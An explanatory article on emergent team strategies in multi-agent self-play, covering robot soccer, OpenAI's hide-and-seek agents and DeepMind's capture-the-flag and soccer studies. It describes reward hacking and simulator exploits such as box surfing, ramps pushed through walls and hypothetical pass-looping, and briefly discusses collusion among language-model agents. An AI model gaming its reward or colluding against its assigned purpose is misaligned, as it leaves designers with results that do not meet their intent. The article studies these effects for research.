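# What emergent team strategies in multi-robot self-play reveal about unintended coordination

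## What is self-play, and when is coordination unintended?

Self-play trains a computer program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. Researchers at IBM used it for backgammon in 1992, and programs for Go, chess, poker and video games followed. In team games the program has partners as well as opponents, and teams trained this way have learned to pass, block and divide up work, although nobody programmed those tactics. Such tactics are emergent strategies, meaning patterns of behaviour that appear through training or interaction and that the training reward does not specify. People often call this behaviour "unintended", which can mean that the designers did not ask for it, did not expect it or did not want it. These are different claims and need different evidence.

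### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, whether in a simulator, a robot or a computer system. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sets two four-legged attackers against one defender in a game of soccer. Five times a second, each robot observes the positions of the ball, the goals and the other robots relative to its own body. It then picks one of 25 options: walk, dribble or kick in any of eight directions, or stop. Separately trained controllers turn that choice into leg movements. The robot's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. It is written π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o.

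Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise a reward, a number that the designers assign to events. In the robot soccer game, scoring a goal adds 1,000 points, conceding one subtracts 1,000, and sending the ball out of bounds subtracts 500. Much smaller rewards and penalties guide the early stages: about 1 for moving the ball forward, 0.3 for approaching it, −3 for crowding another robot, and −5 when an opponent is near the ball. Training increases the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at time step t and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

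None of the listed rewards is for passing, but the designers did nudge the robots towards dividing the work. Only the teammate closest to the ball earns the 0.3 points for approaching it, and the crowding penalty keeps the other one away. Su and colleagues stress that they gave "no explicit reward" for coordinated behaviour, which is true of passing but slightly overstated for the division of work.

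Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once, each adjusting its policy to raise its own reward. This is harder than training one agent because each agent's environment includes the others, which keep changing. Designers who want cooperation commonly use a team reward, which gives every member of a team the same score regardless of who earned it. For example, in the hide-and-seek game from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), every hider got +1 while all the hiders were hidden and −1 when a seeker saw any of them.

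### How a reward for goals teaches passing

An example with invented numbers shows what a team reward can do. An attacker with the ball scores with probability 0.20 if it shoots. If it passes, the ball arrives with probability 0.70, and the receiver, which has a better angle, then scores with probability 0.40. A pass therefore leads to a goal with probability 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28.

Early in training the robots act almost at random, and now and then one accidentally kicks the ball to its teammate. A thousand of these accidental passes lead to about 280 goals, while a thousand shots lead to about 200. The learning algorithm reinforces whatever was followed by more reward, so the robots learn to pass even though they are rewarded only for goals. If the attackers pass in a share p of their attacks, they score in 0.20 + 0.08p of them, which is highest when they always pass. The whole team must share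 the reward, because if only the scorer were rewarded, a robot that passed would give up a 0.20 chance of reward and get nothing. The receiver must also be able to finish. Since 70% of passes arrive, passing beats shooting only if the receiver scores from more than 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%, of the balls it gets. Below that, a team that tries passing scores less, so the algorithm makes passing less likely, even though it would be the better tactic with a more skilled receiver.

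Now the defenders learn too. They cover the pass, so it arrives only 40% of the time and passing scores with probability 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. That leaves the shooter freer, and a solo shot now scores with probability 0.30, so the attackers go back to shooting.

| Chance of a goal | Defenders press the shooter | Defenders cover the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker shoots | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Attacker passes | 0.28 | 0.16 |

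In every cell of this table, one side would gain by switching, so the two sides can keep switching forever. The only stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, is for both to mix their choices at random. If the attackers pass in 5 attacks out of 11 and the defenders cover the pass in 4 out of 11, the attack scores about 23.6% of the time, and neither side can change that on its own. An attacker that can see what the defender is doing doesn't need to choose at random. It can pass when pressed and shoot when free, scoring with probability 0.28 or 0.30. Su and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in their robots' policy, which passes against some defenders and runs with the ball alone against others.

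### Forms of self-play

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version of a policy against only the latest version. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this works when strategies can be clearly ranked by strength but can go in circles when they cannot, as in the table above. The attackers learn to pass, unlearn it once the defenders cover the pass, and later have to learn it again. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, calls this problem "forgetting", in which an agent keeps improving against its current self while losing the ability to beat an older one.

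Fictitious self-play keeps old versions of a policy in a pool and draws opponents from it. The tenth policy, for example, trains against each of the previous nine equally often. Suppose the pool holds seven defenders that press and four that cover, and that shooting and passing each score 23.6% of the time against it. An attacker then has no reason to drop either. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues point out in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the pool's mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The example above is such a game if each team counts as one player. The guarantee may not hold for real teams, whose members see different things and choose separately.

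The soccer robots trained in this way, one side at a time. The attackers began against defenders that moved at random or chased the ball. Once the attackers' win rate plus half their draw rate reached a set threshold (0.8 in the one-against-one version), a snapshot of their policy joined the pool and the defenders trained next. This is self-play in a loose sense, because both attackers run the same network, so each plays alongside a copy of itself, but their opponents come from a separate series of defender policies.

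*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when opponents are drawn evenly, agents waste games on those too weak or too strong to teach them anything. A prioritised version draws the more troublesome opponents more often. League training also fills the pool with agents that have different jobs. In the StarCraft league of Vinyals and colleagues, main agents tried to beat everyone, main exploiters played only against the current main agents to find their flaws, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole population. Twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players. A similar soccer league would include a defender whose only task is to break up the pass that the current attackers use most.

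In all these forms of self-play, each side faces new problems as the other improves. This sequence of problems is called an autocurriculum, and it is a major reason self-play produces tactics nobody planned.

### Training together, playing apart

A central controller could direct both robots in a pass, but it would have to choose among 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of actions, or more than two quadrillion combinations for a team of eleven. It would also need fast and reliable communication with every player. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the usual way to avoid these problems. During training, which mostly happens in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use any information, including the full state of the game and the policies of all the other agents. During play, each agent acts only on its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*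 (2026), a survey of the field's methods, calls this the dominant approach to cooperative problems.

The extra information typically enters through a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward the team can expect from the current situation. In the toy example, at a stage when the attackers always shoot against a pressing defender, the critic takes the whole pitch as input and rates the attack at 0.20. One attacker then happens to pass. The rating rises to 0.40 if the ball arrives and drops to zero if it doesn't, so the average change is 0.70 × 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.20 = +0.08. The algorithm credits that gain to the passer, who may never touch the ball again, and makes the same pass slightly more likely next time. Over thousands of such small updates, the other robot also learns where to stand.

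After training, the designers discard the critic and keep one policy per robot. The probability of any joint move is then the product π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the two robots' own observation histories. No term in that product links the robots during play. Their moves fit together because the algorithm shaped each policy while the other was playing. On the real pitch, the robots of Su and colleagues broadcast their positions to one another but not their plans.

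Some of what a team learns this way may be convention, an arbitrary way of acting that works only because the partners also follow it. For example, always passing to the left works if the teammate always runs left, but the same pass is useless to a newcomer who runs right.

### Three meanings of "unintended"

In the mildest sense, coordination is unintended when the reward has no term for it, even if the designers hoped to see it. Much of the published work on robot soccer fits this description. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), robots learned to search for the ball, scramble after it and block shots from a reward for playing soccer that had no term for any of these behaviours. Passing among the four-legged robots is another example. It was not surprising, because Su and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which passing had emerged,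 and they chose their training method because they expected it to produce team strategies. Readers can check this kind of claim against the list of rewards.

Behaviour can also be unintended because nobody predicted it. Suppose the two attackers start swapping sides just before each kick-off, which delays the defender by half a second. No one on the project predicted this, and no one minds. The evidence that a behaviour was unpredicted is the designers' own report. Baker and colleagues write that they had thought one of the hiders' defences was the last stage of their hide-and-seek game and "were surprised" when two more strategies followed. There is no reason to doubt them, but predictions written down before training would be stronger evidence than later recollection.

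Robots may also behave in ways their designers did not want. For example, if engineers add a small reward for every completed pass, the attackers might pass back and forth in their own half until time runs out. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as the designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects many real cases, including a boat in a racing game that kept circling through the same bonus blocks instead of finishing the course.

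Designers can predict behaviour that they don't want. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) describes a robot rewarded for kicking the ball fast towards the goal. The designers capped that reward at 6.0 because they expected the agent to exploit it with excessive ball speeds.

A surprise isn't necessarily bad, either. Krakovna and colleagues put two unexpected solutions at opposite ends of one spectrum. One is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played to the surprise of experts and which helped it win a game. The other came from a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It flipped the red block over instead, because its reward measured the height of the block's bottom face. They add that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. That seems right, because the algorithm did the same thing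 in both cases, and only someone who knows the purpose of the task can say which result was welcome.

Designers use learning partly to get solutions they did not predict. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that anyone who could specify the ideal behaviour completely could use that specification as the program and skip the learning. Designers therefore train agents on incomplete requests, and an agent may find the gaps in a request as well as good solutions. In a team, the designer has an intention F* for the whole system but can only give each agent its own local target, F₁ to F_N. The paper uses "emergence" in a narrow sense, for cases where the agents meet all the local targets and the system still violates F*. The robots that pass to and fro fit this definition, since each collects its reward and the team never scores. The definition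 covers only unwanted behaviour, so it excludes the robots that swap sides, whereas most authors use "emergent" for all three kinds.

The word "collusion" is similarly ambiguous. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes an incident among language-model agents, which are large language models that plan and act with tools over many steps. It gives the investigators' working definition of collusion as agents cooperating for an advantage on their task "in a way their developers did not intend". Taken literally, this definition also covers harmless surprises. It is clearer to reserve "collusion" for coordination that serves some or all of the agents against the purpose set for them.

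### Teamwork and exploits

An exploit is a tactic that gains reward through a flaw in the simulator, the rules, the scoring or an opponent. It doesn't require a team. In an example collected by Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. Teamwork can also occur without an exploit, as in a well-timed pass against an alert defender. Designers may even want exploits. The StarCraft league uses exploiter agents to find them so that the main agents learn to defend against them.

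A single tactic can both be cooperative and exploit an opponent's weakness. When the trained attackers of Su and colleagues met a defender with a hand-written policy that always walks towards the ball, the two robots cooperated by passing around it and scored, exploiting the fact that it never covers the pass. In the toy game, passing earns 0.28 goals per attack against a defender that always presses, while an attack earns 0.236 against one that mixes pressing and covering in the right proportions. Always pressing therefore concedes between four and five more goals per hundred attacks.

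A tactic from late in the same robots' training is harder to classify. One attacker blocks the defender's path while its teammate moves round behind them and plays the ball forward for a shot. This is plainly teamwork, but a referee in human soccer might well call it obstruction, in which case the robots have also found a gap in their rules. The reward included a penalty of 3 for being too close to another robot and a penalty of 5 for an opponent near the ball, so it favoured keeping the defender away from the ball without specifying how.

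## What did the hide-and-seek agents do that surprised their designers?

The hide-and-seek study that Baker and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2019 is the best-known case of self-play producing tactics its designers did not foresee. The agents built forts, broke into them with ramps, and eventually rode around the arena on boxes. The designers expected most of these tactics, despite their reputation as surprises. The famous exception was riding on boxes, which takes only one agent. The clearest example of unpredicted teamwork is in the paper's appendix, which describes a variant of the game where three hiders pushed their opponents into a corner and walled them in.

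### The game

Two teams of one to three agents play in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, two ramps, and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them long. An agent can move in any direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees objects and other agents only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. It also has 30 range sensors spaced evenly around its body.

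A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gains a point if the whole team is hidden and loses a point if any hider is seen. The seekers get the opposite score. Agents lose 10 points for straying too far outside the arena.

Agents receive no direct reward for using boxes or ramps. Moving them can still be worthwhile, because training discounts a reward by only 0.2% for each step of delay. At the first step of the game, a point that will be scored on the last step is worth about 62% of its full value, so hiders can benefit later from work they do in the preparation phase.

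All the agents run the same network, but each acts on its own observations and memory. When the researchers gave every agent a separate network, the same stages appeared but took more games.

### Six stages

At first the hiders run away and the seekers chase them. After about 25 million games, the hiders begin to build forts. They push boxes together or against a wall during the preparation phase, lock them, and stay inside. After another 75 million games, the seekers learn to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. Within 10 million more games, the hiders learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building the fort.

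These counts are approximate. The count for ramp defence is about 110 million games, but elsewhere the paper gives 132 million games and 34 hours of training for the same stage.

Baker and colleagues had thought this defence was the last stage. No new stage appeared for roughly 270 million more games, but at about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to use the locked ramps where they stood. A seeker drags a box to a ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it to the fort, which the researchers called box surfing. A long period of training without new strategies is therefore not a reliable sign that none will appear.

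In the simulator, an agent standing on a box can grip it and slide along with it, because the movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. That force comes from outside the agent and the box, so nothing cancels it. A person standing on a crate can't move it this way, because their feet would have to push against the crate itself, and the forces between feet and crate would cancel.

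The hiders responded by locking all the boxes as well as the ramps before they built their fort. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* places this sixth stage at about 458 million games. The tactic only partly worked, and the hiders' average reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

The reward does not specify any of these tactics, so all of them are emergent, but not all of them surprised the team. According to Quanta Magazine, whose reporter interviewed two of the researchers, the first four were not a surprise, and the team had expected forts in particular. The team had not expected box surfing, and OpenAI wrote in its own account of the project that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

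It is less clear whether box surfing was also unwanted. The paper lists it among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment, and calls for methods of building environments "without these unwanted behaviors". Bowen Baker, the first author, told Quanta Magazine that the team found it exciting. Both reactions make sense, because box surfing is a flaw if the aim is realistic physics, but it was also good evidence for the paper's main claim that competition keeps producing new strategies.

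### How much of it was teamwork?

Baker and colleagues write that agents must learn to coordinate within their team at every stage. Their own experiments show that the six stages can appear without any teammates. To find out what the progression depends on, they retrained the agents in less varied versions of the game:

| Walls | Team size | Boxes and starting positions | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
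| Varied | One to three | Number, shapes and positions all vary | Six |
| Varied | One | Number, shapes and positions all vary | Six |
| Varied | One | Seven boxes of set shapes, positions vary | Six |
| None | One to three | Number, shapes and positions all vary | Four |
| None | One | Number, shapes and positions all vary | Two, with boxes as moving shields |
| None | One | Seven boxes of set shapes, positions vary | Two, with boxes as moving shields |
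| None | One | Seven boxes of set shapes, positions always the same | Two |

With random walls, one hider playing against one seeker went through the full sequence of tactics, including box surfing and the defence against it. A team can share these tactics, but they can arise from competition without teammates, so their appearance alone is not evidence of coordination.

Team size did matter in the arena without walls. Games with up to three agents a side reached four stages, while lone hiders ran away holding a box between themselves and the seeker. A likely reason is that hiders can use walls as sides of a fort. Without walls, a hider has to enclose itself completely in 96 steps, which is easier with help. Team size may not be the only cause, though, because varying it also gives the agents more varied experience, which the researchers found helps in itself.

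The paper also offers some direct evidence of teamwork. Hiders often fetched separate boxes and brought them to the same building site. When defending against box surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes in the preparation phase than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that larger teams divide the labour.

The percentages alone don't establish that the hiders coordinate. Suppose a lone hider locks three quarters of the boxes, and a second hider also locks three quarters, chosen independently. The chance that both miss a given box is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so together they lock 15/16 of the boxes, which is 25% more than one hider. A third such hider would raise the gain to 31%. These figures are close to the published ones, although the hiders in the example ignore one another. A better test would compare real teams with pairs of hiders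 that cannot see each other.

Recorded games show the hiders dividing up the work. A World Economic Forum article (2019) describes one hider preparing the fort while the other dealt with the ramps, because there often wasn't time for both hiders to go after them. The most intricate example comes from a simpler version of the game, called the quadrant environment, which has one room in a corner, two boxes and a ramp that nobody can lock. The hiders defend themselves by taking the ramp into the room and blocking the doors with the boxes. In one game, while one hider pulls the ramp inside, its teammate drags a box out of the corner and passes it over, and then they block the doors together.

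That pass is hard to explain as two agents acting without regard to each other. But it comes from one illustrated game, and the paper does not report how often such passes happened or how much worse the hiders did without them.

### The trap nobody expected

The researchers also tried to influence where the hiders built their forts and how large they made them. In one variant, they put five food pellets near the middle of the arena. The hiders earned extra points for eating, but only after the preparation phase and only while the whole team was hidden. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food.

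In a harder version, the food disappeared when a hider came close and reappeared elsewhere in a central square, so the fort had to enclose the entire square. Hiders learned to build one that large when the square's side was a fifth of the arena's, and learned about three times faster when it was a sixth. Increasing the side from a fifth to a quarter enlarged the square only from 4% to about 6% of the arena's area, but with the larger square, hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves instead of enclosing the square as intended.

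A third variant, the food protection game, removed hiding from the reward. It had three hiders, two seekers, seven long boxes and 50 food pellets scattered over a central square two thirds as wide as the arena. Each pellet a seeker ate gave every seeker 3 points and took 3 from every hider. Only the hiders could move during the preparation phase, which was the first 100 of 200 steps. The hiders were frozen for the last 60 steps, so whatever they had built had to protect the food without their help. After the preparation phase, they also lost a point for being too close to the outer wall, a penalty meant to keep them near the food.

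After about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders had learned to trap the seekers in a corner of the arena. The designers had expected them to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible. During the preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move but can be pushed, two hiders push them into the corner. The third follows at a distance and, once the pushing is done, quickly grabs a long box to start closing the corner, leaving its teammates a way out. The hiders use two long boxes for the barrier. Baker and colleagues describe the strategy as "completely surprising to us".

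The trap was the better plan because it needed less wall. The food covered about 44% of the arena, so a fort around it would have needed walls with a total length of nearly three times the arena's width. A corner already has two walls, so the hiders only had to close off enough space for two seekers.

The trap also depended on the team reward, as passing does in soccer. The hider that hung back did none of the pushing, so it would have had no reason to wait if each hider had been rewarded only for its own pushing.

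Small changes to the penalty for standing near the wall affected how the trap worked and how quickly the hiders learned it. Without the penalty, they learned the trap in half the training, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied from the start of the game, the trap took twice as long to emerge, and the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box as a pole to push the seekers from further away. The hiders learned the same basic plan in all three versions, so the trap is unlikely to have been a fluke of one training run.

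The designers did not predict this coordination and had hoped for a different result, but the hiders achieved their assigned goal of protecting the food. The trap relied on a gap in the rules, not on faulty physics. Carrying off the seeker while it counts would be cheating in a playground game, but these rules only stopped the seekers from moving themselves and did not stop anyone else from moving them.

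### Exploits and repairs

Other tactics were plainly unwanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, describes one from early builds of the game, when the arena had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The researchers then put walls around the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

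Later the hiders found another way to keep ramps from the seekers. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, the simulator's handling of contact let it pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. This earned the same reward as locking the ramps at the edge.

The list of six stages therefore depends partly on which flaws the designers repaired. They prevented the endless run, so it is not a stage, but they left in the force that makes box surfing possible, so surfing and the defence against it became stages five and six. If agents could have used that force only while on the ground, the progression might well have ended with ramp defence, as the designers had expected.

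### What the progression depended on

Batch size strongly affected whether the agents learned ramp defence. The learning algorithm updates the policy after averaging over a batch of experience, and the standard batch held 64,000 segments of play, each ten steps long. Halving the batch barely changed the number of games the agents needed to learn ramp defence. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000 segments, they did not learn it in the games allotted.

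One plausible reason is that useful accidents are rare. *AutoDIME* (2022), a study of automatically chosen starting positions in the quadrant game, explains that an agent has to discover by chance that moving an object in a certain way gives it an advantage, and that this is less likely in a larger arena. A small batch may contain too few of these accidents to stand out from the noise.

The critic's information about the arena was just as important. Baker and colleagues repeated the training with a critic limited to the agent's own observations. With the same amount of computing, the agents learned to use ramps but never learned to defend against them. Training also needed far more games after either of two seemingly minor rule changes: giving each agent its own locks, which teammates could not open, or changing the minimum number of long boxes.

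To check whether competition was responsible for the forts, the team also trained agents on curiosity, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. When the reward tracked only the positions of the boxes, these agents moved boxes around a lot. When it tracked everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, they moved the boxes far less. They also showed no sign of building anything, and OpenAI describes their movements as "seemingly undirected", whereas competition had given the hide-and-seek agents a reason to put a box in a particular place.

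### Little of the skill carried over

The researchers then tested whether the agents had learned anything more general. They reset the last layer of the trained network and trained it further on five new tasks. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to an untrained network and to one trained on curiosity.

The hide-and-seek network did slightly better than both the curiosity network and the untrained network on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an order it had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. It did slightly worse than the curiosity network at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, it ended up no better than the untrained network and took slightly longer to learn, even though its agents had built forts in millions of games.

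Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills were too entangled with the original game to be reused. In a further test that supports this, a network taken from the running-and-chasing stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two construction tasks as networks from later stages. Memory and navigation did improve over the stages. On the lock-and-return task, the network from the last stage scored 20% better than the one from the first.

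All five tasks are for a single agent, so they don't test whether teamwork carries over. The closest experiment put four to six hiders on a team, though training had never used more than three. Their reward declined only gradually, even though a larger team is harder to hide. But the added hiders were copies of the same policy, so the experiment doesn't show how hiders would manage with a partner from another training run, which might have different conventions about who fetches the ramps.

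### Later repeats and extensions

The main results come from one laboratory and three training runs. Even if all three runs reached all six stages, that would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% per run, since at that rate three successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The game is also bounded, and the researchers thought the agents would probably not get past six stages in it. They also noted that single statistics can mislead, because reward can stay level while both teams improve, and box surfing showed up as only a slight rise in box movement.

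Some outside experts doubted that the study added much. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in it, given self-play's earlier successes in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. That is fair as a comment on the algorithm, but hide-and-seek is still a useful case because it is easy to see what the agents are doing and compare it with what the designers expected.

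The closest replication is in *SRL* (2023), by Mei, Fu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, who built a system for large-scale reinforcement learning. They used the original game, network and training settings, and their agents went through the first four stages, reaching ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI's. The same stages appeared in an arena twice the size, although this took almost twice as long on the same hardware. The results are good evidence that forts, ramp use and ramp defence are repeatable, but they do not extend to box surfing, and they are not fully independent because Yi Wu is an author of both papers.

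*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports four stages in a quadrant game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Baker and colleagues had also found four stages in their own quadrant game.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, changed much more. Their agents fly, which makes ramps pointless, and their hiders learn through four levels of increasing difficulty. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in after about 2.3 million steps. But the researchers rewarded hiders for closing a door or window, which encouraged fort building. Hiders trained without the graded levels learned only to run away. Despite its title, the study provides little evidence about whether forts emerge from the rules of hide-and-seek alone.

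Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to repeating the full experiment. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rewrote the game to run on a graphics processor at 1.9 million steps a second. They estimate that the whole progression, about 115 billion steps, would take a day and a half on a single consumer card, but they measured the speed without carrying out the training. Their version also uses different physics code, so researchers could use it to test whether box surfing depends on the details of OpenAI's simulator.

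In *AgentGarten* (2026), the most recent return to the game, a pretrained AI model plays hide-and-seek from first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. Its network does not change between games. Instead, after every round of five games, the hider and the seeker each review what went wrong and add written lessons to a playbook for the next round. Hiders were using panels to build shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by round 10 (within 50 games). The corresponding figures in 2019 were 25 million and 100 million games. In one game, a seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

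The paper warns against reading these numbers as a ratio of learning speeds, because pretraining already teaches a model what ramps and walls are for. The training data may even include accounts of the 2019 experiment, which was widely reported. The model still had to learn how to carry out such plans from what it could see. The setting also has only one hider and one seeker, which take turns, so the speed-up applies to tool use and doesn't show how quickly such agents would learn to work as a team.

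## What team tactics emerged in simulated soccer and similar games?

Hide-and-seek gave little firm evidence of teamwork, because a lone hider facing a lone seeker developed the same tactics. Three DeepMind studies, published between 2018 and 2021, measured teamwork more directly in capture the flag and two-a-side soccer. In both games, players clustered for part of their training and later learned to split up. There is good evidence that the soccer players learned to keep apart, but weaker evidence that they pass on purpose. Comparable teamwork in full teams of eleven has so far needed much more help from designers.

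### Capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained on a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a map that changes every game. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home, provided its own team's flag is still there. A tagged player drops the flag if carrying it and returns to its own base. Each agent sees only its own screen and cannot send messages to its teammate.

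Agents that received a reward only for winning learned nothing, because one result after five minutes gives too little information about thousands of actions. The researchers therefore gave points for 13 events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. They trained 30 agents at once, each for about 450,000 games, and gave each agent its own weights for the 13 events. Every so often, the system compared two agents, replaced the weaker one with a copy of the stronger, and randomly altered a few of the copy's reward weights. This method, called population-based training, selects for reward weights that help agents win. Each agent's teammates and opponents came from this population, so it had to play with a variety of partners.

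To see which habits the agents had formed, the researchers cut recorded games into two-second clips. They described each clip by yes-or-no features, such as whether the teammate was visible and who held each flag. An algorithm sorted the clips into 32 groups without human labels, and the researchers then examined and named the groups.

Early in training, the agents began waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common midway through and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became common again towards the end. Someone who studied the agents only at the midpoint would have listed following teammates as one of their main tactics.

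Over the same period, the large weight that agents had given to picking up the opponents' flag fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. These changes fit the return of home defence. Jaderberg and colleagues do not explain why following a teammate became less common. It may have declined because two players who move together can't attack and defend at the same time.

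None of the 13 events is following, waiting or guarding, so these habits are emergent. Human players commonly use the same tactics. The researchers wanted cooperative play and got it, but they do not report predicting any of these specific habits.

A variant without opponents gives a rough measure of how well two agents work together. Pairs of fully trained agents captured 37 flags per match, compared with 14 for scripted bots and 9 for agents trained by ordinary self-play with the game's standard points. But better navigation would also raise this score, and the comparison doesn't include an agent playing alone, so it can't show how much the second player adds.

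The agents could also play with human teammates they had not trained with. In a tournament with 40 human participants, two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two humans. Humans beat a pair of agents only when teamed with another agent, and these mixed teams had about a 5% chance of winning. This suggests that the agents' cooperation did not depend entirely on conventions known only to them, although the agent in a mixed team may have won those games mostly on its own.

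After six hours of practice on a single fixed map, two professional game testers could beat the agents consistently. They talked to each other as they played, and won by charting the agents' most common routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time.

### Two-a-side soccer

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) applied the same training method to soccer in a physics simulator. Each player is a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. Players pass through one another, so they cannot block or foul. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds. For each match, the system drew four players at random from a population of 32.

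The players earned reward for scoring and lost it for conceding. They also earned small rewards for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal, but none for passing or staying apart. Training again adjusted the reward weights based on match results, and the weight on moving towards the ball soon fell.

At first the players moved at random, and then they all chased the ball. As they did, teammates spent less and less time at least 5 metres apart. Later they spread out again and ran less directly at the ball. The total number of passes hardly changed during training, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, while interceptions over the same distance did not. The total is a poor guide to deliberate passing because the researchers counted any two successive kicks by teammates as a pass, so two teammates scrambling for the ball can produce many passes.

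Liu and colleagues also measured how much a player's actions change when another player moves, which they call counterfactual policy divergence. At each step, they replaced one part of what a player observed, such as its teammate's position, with ten other possible values. They compared the player's action probabilities before and after each replacement using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)], where p and q are the two sets of probabilities.

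Suppose a player kicks left with probability 0.8 when its teammate is on the left and 0.2 when its teammate is on the right, and kicks right the rest of the time. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln ¼, or about 0.83. For a player that ignores its teammate, the divergence is zero.

Moving the ball had the largest effect throughout training. The other players' influence began to grow after about 5 billion steps, when the players stopped running straight at the ball. Moving the teammate had more effect than moving either opponent. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that players learned to use a teammate before learning to watch their opponents.

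In a more direct test, one player had the ball, both opponents stood in front of it in the centre, and its teammate stood on the left or the right. After 5 billion steps of training, the player tried to dribble through. In 100 five-second trials with the teammate on one side, there were no passes and 100 interceptions. With the teammate on the other side, there were 31 passes and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, the same agent made 76 passes with the teammate on the first side and 56 with the teammate on the second, and interceptions fell to 24 and 27 respectively. In one trial, one attacker passed to the other and received a return pass, as human players do to get round a defender.

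The designers hoped for this coordination, since they built the game to study cooperation. No single best way to play emerged. Among three strong teams, A won or drew 60% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71% against C, and C won or drew 65% against A.

### Humanoid players

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), the players have humanoid bodies with 56 separately controlled joint movements, so they have to learn to run before they can play. They first learned to imitate about an hour and three quarters of motion-capture recordings of human players. They then practised four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking to a fixed point. Finally, they played two-a-side matches in populations of 16 for 80 billion steps, which took six weeks. Play reached a similar standard in all three runs of the experiment.

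They measured crowding with a score for division of labour:

1 − (share of time both teammates are within 2 metres of the ball) ÷ (share of time at least one is)

The score is zero if both players always go to the ball together and one if they never do. It fell during the first day of training, as the players learned to run and win the ball, and then rose above 0.85. By then, when one player was near the ball, the other was also there less than 15% of the time and was often already running upfield.

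Several other measures changed in the same direction:

| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of moving the ball, compared with moving the teammate | 40 times as large | Less than 5 times |
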